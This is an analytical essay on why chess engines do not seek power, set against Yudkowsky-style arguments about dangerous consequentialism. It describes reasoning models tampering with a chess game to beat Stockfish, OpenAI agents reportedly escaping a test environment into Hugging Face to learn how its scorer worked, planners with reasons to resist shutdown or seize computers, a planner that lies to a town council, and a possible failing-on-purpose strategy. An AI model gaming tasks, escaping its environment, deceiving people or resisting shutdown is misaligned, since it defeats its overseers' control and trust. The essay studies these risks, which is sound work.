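A machine trying to prove a mathematical hypothesis can affect whether it finds a proof, but not whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematics determines which proofs are correct, but finding one takes time, electricity and hardware. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the value of a move, but which move a program finds depends on its computer and how long it searches.

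Suppose a planner has a formal objective that scores its chosen move against the reference opponent. Let v(m) be the score of move m, and let m(k) be the move that the planner would find with an amount of computing power k. If the planner can decide how much computing power to use, it can score that decision by

V(k) = E( v(m(k)) ).

Suppose the planner estimates that it will find a move worth 0.60 on its present computer and one worth 0.64 with a hundred times as much computing power. The option "take over more machines, then search" scores 0.64, so the planner chooses it. The planner gains nothing by upsetting its opponent or falsifying the result, and v is still completely formal, but its decision can now affect its score through the computers it uses.

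The same reasoning can apply to being switched off. If giving no move scores zero, a planner that expects to find a move worth 0.60 loses 0.60 when someone turns it off before it answers. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, at least until it has moved.

In the eight-planner example, a formal objective was enough to prevent steering because every option had a fixed chess value. A formal objective does not reliably confine a planner if the planner's options include ways to change its own computation and its world model predicts how those changes will improve its choice.

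Both are missing in ordinary engines, even when the amount of computation varies. During most of KataGo's training, Wu had it search up to 1,000 positions on a randomly chosen quarter of its turns and 200 on the rest. The longer searches generally found better moves, but the program never compared searching longer with searching less, so it had no way to prefer more computing power.

How much a planner would gain from more computing power depends on the problem. In a chess endgame that a tablebase covers, it would gain nothing. In a difficult middlegame, it can gain at most the difference in expected result between the move it would find now and the best move. The gain may be much larger for an unsolved problem in mathematics. If the planner has only a one percent chance of finding a proof on its present hardware, more computing power could add almost the whole reward.

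Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a general version of the argument for seizing resources. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state sᵢ, and give the agent a utility function that adds up a separate score for each region:

U(s) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(sᵢ).

The agent is indifferent to region i if its utility for that region, Uᵢ, is the same for every state of the region. Actions in one region can produce resources that make new actions possible in another. A plan for a region is called a "cheap lunch" if it gains new resources and permanently uses up none. If the agent is indifferent to the region and has the resources to start the plan, adding the plan never lowers the agent's utility, and raises it whenever the best available strategy needs the resources that the plan produces.

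A chess planner is indifferent to the room, which in the model means that nothing in its utility function counts against using the room for something else, even if there are people in it. An agent will trade with people only as long as trade brings it more than taking what they have. Even an agent that cares somewhat about the region where people live may interfere with it.

The model does not fit chess exactly. Its agent always picks the best feasible strategy without needing time to find it, so resources matter only because they make new actions possible. In chess, more computing power helps a player choose among the legal moves but adds no new ones. To apply the model, we would have to treat "play the best move" as an action that becomes available only after enough computation. The conclusion would then be the same as in the example with 0.60 and 0.64, and would need the same assumptions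 about the planner's options and world model.

A designer could remove this incentive by scoring every option as if the planner's computing power were fixed, much as the path-specific objective ignored the effect of pushing a person into the river. The planner would still use whatever computer it had, but taking over another one would not raise its score. The same question arises for a planner that only works out what would succeed in a hypothetical situation, since it still runs on a real computer.

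### Language models told to beat a chess engine

A language model that can only send moves through a harness has little opportunity to win except by playing well. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) instructed models to win against Stockfish in an environment where the models could run commands on a computer as well as play chess. Some models interfered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. This is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

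The behaviour was most common in OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It tried to interfere in 45 of 122 games, or 37 percent, and won this way in seven. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, tried in 11 of 74 games, or 15 percent, and never succeeded. With samples this small, the underlying rates could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

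Prompting made a large difference. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did not interfere without such a hint. A later version of the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 often interfered by default, but this result comes from the same research group and is not an independent replication.

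We would expect the hint to have this effect on a planner that compares ways of winning. In the eight-planner example, the disturbance won with probability 0.90 and the best chess move with 0.65. If the program had been strong enough to win 95 percent of its games by chess alone, it would have left the speaker off, even with wide actions, a broad model and a physical objective. These language models had almost no chance of beating Stockfish on the board, so even an unreliable trick could look better than playing on. A very strong player might behave well in the same test only because it had no need to cheat.

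But the experiment does not establish that the models had a physical objective. They were instructed to win, with no rule against winning by other means, so a model might have interpreted the instruction as allowing interference. Models also learn from many programming tasks in which running commands and changing files is the normal way to succeed. A model could do the same in a chess game without comparing the consequences of each option.

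A follow-up could vary the instruction while keeping the game and the available commands the same. One group of models would be told to get a win recorded, and another to find the strongest legal moves, whatever the recorded result. If interference disappeared in the second group, the wording would have given the models something close to a formal objective. If it continued, misunderstanding the task would be a less likely explanation. The experiment would also need easier opponents, to distinguish a model that stays within the limits of the game from one that predicts it will win anyway.

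The same question about what a system is trying to achieve came up on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to the research organisation METR, they apparently did this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

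## The argument that hard problem-solving requires dangerous consequentialism

Years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some AI safety researchers argued that any system good enough at hard problems would tend to be dangerous. On this view, finding a winning strategy takes much the same ability whatever the goal, so a machine that can work out how to cure a disease is close to one that can work out how to take over the world. Chess engines look like a counterexample, because they excel at finding winning strategies and do no harm. To judge whether they are one, we need to know which of the argument's premises they fail to meet.

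### The 2021 dialogue

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed the argument at length in a written conversation in September 2021. Ngo hoped that AI systems would be able to do useful research on AI safety well before they could take over the world. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely. He expected that once one group could build a dangerously powerful system, many others would be able to within three months to two years, and one of them would destroy the world. The first group would therefore have to use its system for what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to prevent this. His stand-in example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on.

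Yudkowsky asks readers not to present any of his points as his main idea, because what he talks about depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. He would rather they reported what he replied. These premises are therefore a reconstruction from his replies, not a proof that he set out himself:

1. Solving a hard problem takes a search for inputs that lead to high-scoring results.
2. The patterns that make such a search work carry over from one domain to another.
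3. The problems most worth solving require a model of the real world.
4. Everything that an AI system outputs has effects in the world.
5. Most objectives defined over a model of the world favour gaining power.

He also replied that hardly anything is true of every possible design. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claims are about the systems people are likely to build first, so a design that was safe only because of some rare insight would not refute them. But nobody needed a rare insight to stop Stockfish from seizing power, so anyone who makes the argument has to explain why it doesn't.

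### Searching for inputs that score well

Ngo suggested that an AI system might understand the world much better than people do and still be much less agentic, meaning less inclined to pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky replied that this would contradict his whole picture of intelligence. He thinks of a hard problem as a search for an input with a high score, where one function gives the result of each input and another scores that result. He chose this abstract wording because more specific terms had confused people.

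The wording of the first premise fits a chess engine exactly. The inputs are the options in A, the first function is the world model M, and the second is the objective U. Stockfish and AlphaZero therefore meet the premise. The three restrictions change what the search covers, but an engine with all three still searches, so it still meets the premise.

Ngo objected that not all impressive thinking is a search. The visual cortex, which processes sight, recognises objects without searching for high-scoring results, and he asked why a planning system couldn't choose its plans the same way. Yudkowsky answered that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. A whole cat catches the mouse even when the surroundings change, so something in the cat, or in the evolution and learning that shaped it, must have found movements that end with a caught mouse. He compared a planning system that isn't consequentialist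 to water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome whatever produced it.

Soares put this as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He compared a plan that works to a laser, because its steps have to line up as the light waves in a laser do. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges fails this test, since it just loses an orange. A plan that reaches a distant target has to avoid such waste, and it also needs ways to get back on course when something goes wrong. Soares added that these corrections make shutdown difficult, because a person switching the machine off is another disturbance that a plan has to correct for if it is to stay on target whatever happens.

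A chess engine does adjust its play to get back on course after any move its opponent makes, but it has no response to being unplugged. A planner can correct extremely well for one kind of disturbance and not at all for another, depending on which disturbances its world model contains.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrated why abilities carry over with a system that learns to drive red cars. It may never drive a blue one, and its designers may teach it to refuse, but they can't easily make it good at driving red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones. A hard problem breaks down into many smaller ones, and he expects training to find patterns that help with all of them before it finds a separate solution to each. Humans have no part of the brain that evolved for designing cars. Evolution selected their ancestors for chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, and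 people with the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants.

Ngo replied that human evolution was a special case. Our ancestors had to spend their days surviving instead of solving mathematical problems, and they passed on so little knowledge through their genes that every child had to learn about the world from scratch. Yudkowsky agreed that both pressures had made people more agentic. Ngo later proposed asking how much extra reward an AI system that designs microscopic machines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If the answer was "very little", training would put little pressure on the system to develop a model of people. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can appear without being rewarded, since humans can build nuclear power plants even though this ability never helped their ancestors have more children.

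This premise fails at least for AlphaZero, because its world model is narrow. Its learning method carried over from chess to Go, but what its chess network learned did not, and a finished chess engine doesn't learn new domains. Humans, who built the nuclear power plants in Yudkowsky's example, keep learning about new domains throughout their lives. When Ngo asked him what separates human-level chess players from human-level colonisers of the galaxy, part of his answer was generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains.

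Soares argued instead that shallowness is part of the reason AlphaZero and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, are not destroying the world. On this view, they have memorised huge numbers of simple patterns, whereas a dangerous system would make deep plans whose parts all work together. This may be true of GPT-3, but we don't need it to explain why AlphaZero isn't dangerous. A program that stored the exact result of every possible chess position would have the deepest possible understanding of chess, but it would still contain no information about arbiters or power supplies.

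Yudkowsky also expected that the first really dangerous system would have something like a dial that makes it more powerful. He pointed out that users can run MuZero with a deeper search, while GPT-3 has no such setting. But when MuZero plays chess, a deeper search only improves its chess, because it finds better options among those its model represents and doesn't add people to the model.

### Theorems, science and one preprogrammed domain

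Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI system that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought it did not. If aliens offered a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, he thought there would be a plausible way to save the world. People could build a system that learned many proof patterns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does, and relied on a huge search for the rest. He later said it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic, though reality might turn out otherwise.

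This is less than Ngo wanted, which was a system that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky was describing one that made up for shallow understanding with memory and search. He warned that human mathematicians reuse the thinking they apply to stone tools and other people, so a deep understanding of mathematics might extend to those subjects too. But the concession still matters for chess, because it means Yudkowsky did not regard powerful search as dangerous in every domain. He doubted that any proof could save the world, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise.

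He gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proving theorems:

- People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- Science involves hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model the real world at all.
- A scientist usually also designs experiments, which means searching for a setup whose outcome will show which hypothesis is right.

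Human judges, hypotheses about the world and experiments each loosen a different restriction on a chess engine. If people judge the results, the system's score may depend on what they believe, and its objective then concerns the physical world. Hypotheses about the world replace a model of only the board. Experiments widen the action space because the system compares possible laboratory procedures.

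Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree, with physics equations that are hardly different from mathematics at one end and people moving around in physical bodies at the other. A system would learn much less about its own situation from a file of the Large Hadron Collider's particle-collision results than from video taken by a body it controls. Yudkowsky agreed that a system that only analysed data it had played no part in collecting would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. However, he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed nothing more than such a system. He also doubted that a small amount of causal reasoning would be much safer than a large amount. As an analogy, he said that to make even one dose of an mRNA vaccine, people in the sixteenth century would have needed most of the knowledge and equipment required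 to make a hundred million.

He then described a possible step between analysing data and doing science. The system would reason about the effects of actions in "only this one preprogrammed domain", which it had not learned in a general way, and would do so in a separate part of the program. AlphaZero almost fits this description. Its programmers supplied the rules of chess, and only its search uses them to work out what follows from a move. MuZero fits less well because it learns its own substitute for the rules. AlphaZero shows that people can build such a system and that it can be far better than any human in its domain, but not that a domain suited to this treatment contains anything like a pivotal act.

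A reader of the dialogue suggested keeping the model narrow by withholding information. A system that designed microscopic machines might need physics and chemistry but no human biology or psychology, and people could test its designs in simulations before building any. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar possibility with Ngo. He called an engineer that never learned "the big picture containing humans" one of the more plausible miracles, but not what he expected to happen. The rules of chess contain no clue that chess players exist, but chemistry data come from instruments that somebody built, and a system good at forming hypotheses might form some about the builders.

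### Outputs that people act on

The fourth premise was a reply to Ngo's distinction between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world," Yudkowsky answered, and labeling the task an intellectual problem in the code comments does not change that. If a superintelligence designed microscopic machines as strings of DNA, he saw no obvious difference in safety between letting it send the strings straight to a laboratory and having a person read them and type them into an email.

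A commenter on the dialogue offered programs that play Pac-Man as a counterexample, since they also affect the world but even the best possible play is harmless. The commenter thought that the danger depends on when a system begins to reason about things that put people in the way of its best strategies, and assumed that Yudkowsky knew this. Stockfish is a similar case, because it meets the fourth premise but its effects outside the game are only side effects.

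Restricting outputs could still limit the damage, and the small-action-space argument in the comments under *Chess bots do not have goals* relies on this. Ngo proposed a similar restriction for plans, under which the system would output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program of this kind, which would print a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. A short plan is useful only if people couldn't have thought of it themselves, and in his view the danger comes from the work needed to find it. Short advice can also lead to anything the people following it can do, whereas each output in chess leads to one legal move.

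Those people could refuse to follow a bad plan. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, considers this reply in a fictionalised conversation with another researcher, John Wentworth. They imagine asking an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. If we listed every plan that might work, most would involve acquiring resources, and most of those would do so in ways that harm people, because human values take a much longer description to specify than "acquire resources" does. A careful researcher could read each plan and reject the harmful ones, but might not recognise them all, and would have to read an enormous number before finding a good one.

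In the comments, jsteinhardt asked why the rarity of good plans should matter so much. Picking out one plan in a hundred takes about 7 bits, and one in ten billion takes about 33. Researchers could train a network to imitate a person's judgments and let it guide the search. Another commenter, habryka, replied that nobody could supply those judgments if each took ten hours. At that speed, judging ten billion plans would take about 11 million years. But jsteinhardt pointed out that the person doesn't have to wait for a good plan, because comparing two bad ones also helps. Researchers had already used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

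That seems a good answer to the problem of numbers, but it helps less with mistakes in the judgments, which the search can still exploit. Ngo had predicted Yudkowsky would say that training on feedback about plans rewards those that receive good feedback, which need not be good plans. Ngo still wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99 percent of its time on the problem and only one percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designed microscopic machines and spent one percent of its time working out how to kill its operators would be lethal.

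### A planner for hypothetical situations

Ngo also tried changing the objective. He imagined a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. If the situation is hypothetical, the system still reasons about consequences, but it isn't trying to bring anything about in its actual situation.

Yudkowsky agreed that this planner was a coherent thing to build and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it, and compared training to evolution, which did not produce people who care only about having as many descendants as possible. He pointed out that a plan that would harm its readers in the imagined situation might harm its real readers too. He added that if someone gave the unchanged planner a description of the actual world, it would become the dangerous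 consequentialist that Ngo had hoped to avoid. Soares expected some readers to object that the planner would only describe plans, whereas a dangerous system would carry them out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but said that a single line of code could remove it.

Stockfish is already a planner of this kind. It can find a good move in a position that has never occurred in any game, and it handles a position from a game in progress in exactly the same way. Switching from the hypothetical position to the actual one is not dangerous, because both descriptions contain only pieces and squares. Giving a planner the actual situation is dangerous only if the description includes the world outside the game.

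When the description does include people, two objectives that sound alike can lead to different choices. For example, a town council might ask a planner how to end a water shortage. The planner could score each of three plans by the chance that it would work if the council followed it, or by the chance that the shortage would end after the planner printed it. The second score also depends on whether the council would accept the plan.

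| Plan | Chance that the council accepts | Score if followed | Score if printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pipes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Repair the pipes, with a false promise of lower taxes | 1.00 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Divert the river from the next town | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.40 |

The planner that scores each plan by the effects of printing it chooses the false promise, because that makes the council certain to agree. The planner that scores each plan by the effects of following it gains nothing by lying, but it chooses to take the next town's water. Ngo was right that the two planners differ. In his summary, both reason about consequences, but only the planner that chooses its words for their effect on the reader is actually a consequentialist. Yudkowsky was also right, because the more honest planner still recommends something harmful that a desperate council might accept.

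The planner that scores each plan as if it will be followed has something like the formal objective in the earlier chess example. Its score for a plan doesn't depend on how the council reacts to reading it, which removes the incentive to manipulate the council. But the next town is part of the situation the planner scores, so the objective does nothing to protect the town.

### Goals that favour power

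Yudkowsky suggested picturing a paperclip maximizer as a broken time machine rather than a mind, to show that the danger doesn't depend on human-like motives. The machine produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. Whether killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, not about the machine's psychology. On this picture, the particular goal hardly matters, because power would help with most goals.

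But a time machine, unlike a planner, selects outputs by their actual results, so it needs no world model and a narrow model can't restrict it. It resembles the evolution of the five-in-a-row program that crashed its opponents, except that it doesn't need to find tricks by chance. A planner such as Stockfish selects actions by the results it predicts. Stockfish would play better on a bigger computer, but this never affects its choice of move because its model contains no computers.

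The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this condition explicit in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. The systems that concern him plan with models that represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. He calls this strategic awareness, and chess engines lack it.

Strategic awareness would lead a system to seek power only if power served its objective. Ngo suggested that training might give a system a rough goal something like obedience, about as strong as the human instinct for survival. Yudkowsky replied that a goal of making paperclips would be much easier to train. Because the world is complicated, even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. A system that models the world and searches for actions can work out this behaviour as it goes along, while a rulebook that achieved the same results would need an unmanageable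 number of rules. Ngo accepted this as a reason why rules can't replace the search, but he still did not see why a system's highest goals had to be about outcomes. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded much work on AI safety, commented that people have good reason to prefer others who follow rules, because they are easier to trust and this is worth some loss of competence.

Goals may also change while a system pursues them. In a comment on Raemon's post, nostalgebraist noted that these arguments usually assume a fixed objective. People who set out to find a new job often want something different by the time they get one. If an AI system's goals shifted similarly, it might not spend years gathering power for a single purpose. But it could do a lot of damage before they shifted, and a system that foresaw the change might try to prevent it.

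### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo responded to Raemon's post with a test. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks and asked where the argument begins to work:

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| A. Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
| B. Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| C. Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| D. Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
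| E. Cure cancer | Open |
| F. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G. Take over the USA | Open |
| H. Solve the problem of making AI safe | Open |
| I. Take over the galaxy | Works, for the sake of argument |

The argument is worded the same way for chess as for curing cancer, so if it fails for chess, it needs some further support to hold for cancer. People need to be highly agentic to cure cancer, but Ngo pointed out that computers beat people so easily at chess because people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking. Perhaps systems less agentic than people could also be better at curing cancer.

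One commenter, DaemonicSigil, guessed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it. Building a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil admitted that nobody knew exactly where the line was. A program that was only very good at trading shares might build a billion-dollar company. But building a company that had to beat established competitors with a product would take a system that could outwit them, and such a system would be a small step from outwitting people in general.

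Isolation explains more than difficulty in Ngo's list. Ngo was more confident that the argument fails for solving the Riemann hypothesis than for founding a billion-dollar company, even though people have founded many such companies and no one has solved the hypothesis. Poetry is a less obvious case. It takes only words, but another commenter, JBlack, noted that human society decides whether a poem is as good as Shakespeare's. JBlack considered the Riemann hypothesis safer than poetry because a system might find it easier to manipulate people into praising a poem than to write a great one.

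Zvi, another commenter, thought chess programs are safe because people can fully describe the space they search. Someone who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish instead of studying the game. To beat AlphaZero, they would start by acquiring resources. Zvi expected a general and powerful AI system to reason in the same way and perhaps to kill its potential opponents. Garrett Baker commented that chess is safe because the program works only with states of the board, where people can say exactly what they want, but added that the program must also be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. This condition concerns the world model more than the list of moves. The list of moves did not stop one of the eight planners from unsettling its opponent.

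Ruby went further and argued that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser could not safely do even task A. If its only goal was to beat the grandmaster, it might seize computers to check that it had made no mistakes, protect its servers from being switched off, and drug its opponent. All three require wide actions and a broad model, and drugging the opponent also requires a physical objective. Under a formal objective, a planner that could already find the best move in every position would have no use for more computers. So unlimited strength alone doesn't lead to Ruby's conclusion.

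Ngo replied to Zvi and Ruby that they were describing the wrong system. Everyone agrees that a highly intelligent and agentic system would do undesirable things when given almost any task. He wanted to know how agentic the first system able to do a given task would be, because people could use that system before anyone built a more dangerous one. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution had shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. An AI system trained on science might be able to solve such problems before it could take over the world.

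The commenter Martin Randall objected with a story about a chess oracle that knows a lot about people. Instead of suggesting a move, it tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair and deliberately loses. Ngo agreed that more agentic systems would do better, but said that a less agentic system can still do very well, so choosing systems for good results need not produce the more agentic kind. His point holds for chess, because an engine that already beats grandmasters almost every time has little to gain from blackmail, but a company with a two percent chance of reaching ten trillion dollars has far more to gain from unusual methods.

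In a comment under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Soares argued that hard plans are too long to write down in advance. Even a chess oracle couldn't list all its moves before the game, because it would need a reply to everything the opponent might do. It would have to see each new position and choose again. Likewise, a plan for a long research project would have to include something that could make sense of unexpected results, and that would be the part people had to make safe. But he thought curing cancer, the task in the original post, might be an exception, because an enormous amount of very fast trial and error might do it without such a plan.

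Ngo found it suspicious that the tasks Yudkowsky considered impossible for safe systems were beyond most people but within reach of Einstein. Yudkowsky had told him that he usually regarded the difference between an ordinary mind and Einstein's as tiny, but that it might matter a great deal here. He thought an AI system of ordinary human intelligence trained only on something like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He did not explain how the danger would arise between those levels. Chess programs improved from beginner to world champion level without any sign of becoming dangerous, which suggests that a threshold, if there is one, doesn't depend only on how far a system surpasses people at its task.

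### Chess in MIRI's later arguments

Soares returned to chess in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He claims that the AI of the time was bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and did not behave much as if it wanted things, and that these were more or less the same fact. He mentions chess as a partial exception to both. An engine that wins however you move reliably steers the game towards checkmating you, as if it wanted to. He uses "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, to describe what a system does and not what it feels.

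The phrase "however you move" also shows the limit of this wanting. An engine keeps pursuing a win whatever legal move its opponent makes, but legal moves are the only obstacles in its model. A large engineering project faces strikes, late deliveries and budget cuts, and a system that could finish it despite all of these would need to model the people behind them. It might then treat a decision to cancel the project as another obstacle. Soares's claim is therefore plausible for engineering, but chess is evidence only for the part about steering towards a goal, not that the steering extends to obstacles outside the task. MIRI's *The Problem* has the same gap when it compares Stockfish's relentlessness on the board with a superintelligence's in the world.

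In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a wider public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. In an essay on the book, Carlsmith finds the claim about strange drives quite plausible but thinks the argument relies too heavily on long-term consequentialist motives. If a system optimises the whole future according to its own values, even small flaws in those values may be disastrous. But people could instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, and then what matters most is its willingness to reject harmful options when they come up.

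Carlsmith compares this to virtue or to following moral rules, because the motive applies to actions and not to distant outcomes. He thinks such a motive can tolerate more error. An image classifier is useful even if it makes some mistakes that no human would make, as long as it correctly labels enough of the images it is given in practice. Likewise, a system's reasons for refusing to seize power could be quite alien, as long as it refused whenever it had the chance to seize power. He admits that a system with some long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples didn't quite rule out. He also shares the authors' alarm at relying on the refusals of systems smarter than people, although he is more optimistic that it might work.

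His proposal gives the objective a larger role than Yudkowsky gave it in his replies to Ngo, and it has none of the three restrictions on a chess engine. The system would have a broad world model, the ability to take harmful actions, and an objective concerning events in the world. It would also have to recognise and reject harmful options even when they would help with its task. Chess engines offer no evidence on whether this would work, because Stockfish never evaluates a harmful option.

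## Whether hard and useful problems can be posed as closed games

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the premise that the problems most worth solving require a model of the real world. Stockfish is a poor test of this premise because nobody needs it to win another game of chess. Useful problems that researchers have turned into games are a better test. A problem is a closed domain if people can write down all its options, rules and scoring. Chess is one, and since 2022 DeepMind has found others in arithmetic, programming and mathematical proof.

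### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices all the time, for example when they run neural networks. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. If you use it twice, first on 2×2 blocks and then within them, you can multiply two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

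Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game for AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero. The game starts from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, S₀, which records the products that each entry of the answer needs. On each turn the player writes down three short lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and the game subtracts the table that they define:

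Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − u ⊗ v ⊗ w.

Each turn stands for one multiplication and loses the player one point. The player wins by reducing the table to zeros, so the highest-scoring win gives the method with the fewest multiplications. Reaching zero also proves that the method is correct, because the tables subtracted during the game must then add up to the original one.

Most of the interesting versions of the game offer more than 10¹² moves on every turn, so AlphaTensor samples moves instead of listing them. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. As far as Fawzi and colleagues knew, nobody had beaten Strassen's 49 there in 50 years. The reduction grows with the size of the matrices, reaching about 22 percent for two 4,096×4,096 matrices, which need six levels of blocks. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor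 reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

AlphaTensor had all three of a chess engine's restrictions. Its options were lists of numbers, its model was subtraction, and its score counted moves.

### Scores that include a stopwatch

Fewer multiplications do not always make a faster program. In another version of the game, Fawzi and colleagues measured each method's running time on a real chip and subtracted a weighted version of it from the final score. They gave AlphaTensor no information about the chips, but it found methods that ran faster on them than Strassen's. These methods used more additions than Strassen's, but in combinations that could be merged efficiently by the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. A method tuned for one chip did less well on another. The compiler was not part of the game's rules,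 but it affected the score, so training could build its effects into the network's estimates.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which a related program, AlphaDev, writes code to sort short lists of numbers. Each move adds one processor instruction, such as copying a value or comparing two values. The game runs the code on test lists and scores it for sorting them correctly and for being short or fast. Three different numbers can come in only six orders, and five in 120, so the tests can cover every case.

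AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and its program for five had 42 instead of 46. The team translated the programs into C++, and after a review they became part of a widely used standard library. The new routines sort lists of five numbers up to 70 percent faster, and lists of more than 250,000 about 1.7 percent faster. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run them trillions of times a day. AlphaDev's search took no account of any of this. People put its programs to use, and they could do so because they had managed to state the problem without describing the world.

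For programs that handle lists of different lengths, the shortest program isn't always the fastest, so AlphaDev's score used real running times. For each measurement, a separate service ran a program on 10,000 random inputs and counted processor cycles. It took the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements, because most disturbances on a shared machine only slow a program down. Part of AlphaDev's objective therefore depended on physical events in a real computer. But the search used a network's predictions of running time instead of waiting for measurements, and the service timed fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs. If AlphaDev explored 12 million programs, the most that Mankowitz and colleagues report, the service timed fewer than 240 of them.

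AlphaDev even met the three conditions for steering a physical variable. Its programs differed in running time, its network predicted the difference, and its score depended on it. This was harmless because AlphaDev could affect and predict almost nothing else outside the game. Its instructions moved and compared numbers, which gave it no obvious way to tamper with the cycle counter. If an instruction had made tampering possible, training could have rewarded it even if AlphaDev had no concept of a counter. A game can stay closed when its score includes a measured running time, provided that the player can change the measurement only by changing how long the program actually takes to run.

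### Proofs in Lean

Proof has rules as strict as those of chess once someone has written the theorem in a formal language. In Lean, a program that checks such proofs, the user builds a proof with commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats this process as a game. A position consists of the known facts and the remaining goals, and a move is a tactic. Lean computes the next position, and AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof values the position by the hardest of them, much as minimax values a move by the opponent's best reply.

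AlphaProof writes its tactics as text, so it has no list of legal moves, and Lean rejects the tactics that fail. To create training material, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into 80 million formal statements. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, only 60 percent of the translations were right. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still practice by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

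At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another program solved the geometry problem, and the two programs together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. However, AlphaProof took two to three days to produce each solution. AlphaProof comes close to the kind of theorem prover that Yudkowsky conceded might be safe.

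AlphaProof also suggests how much a planner with a formal objective could gain from more computing power. It solved 33.2 percent of a set of past Olympiad problems when given two minutes per problem on one of Google's chips. It solved 58.3 percent with 500 days of chip time per problem, much of which went into practising on variants of the problem. In training, a separate program set the search budgets and allowed more search after recent failures. A planner that knew this might have failed on purpose to get more search, but AlphaProof's search predicted only the effects of proof tactics.

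### AlphaEvolve and what followed

Since AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, researchers have combined closed scoring with general language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced that year, keeps a population of programs. Language models propose changes to the programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes.

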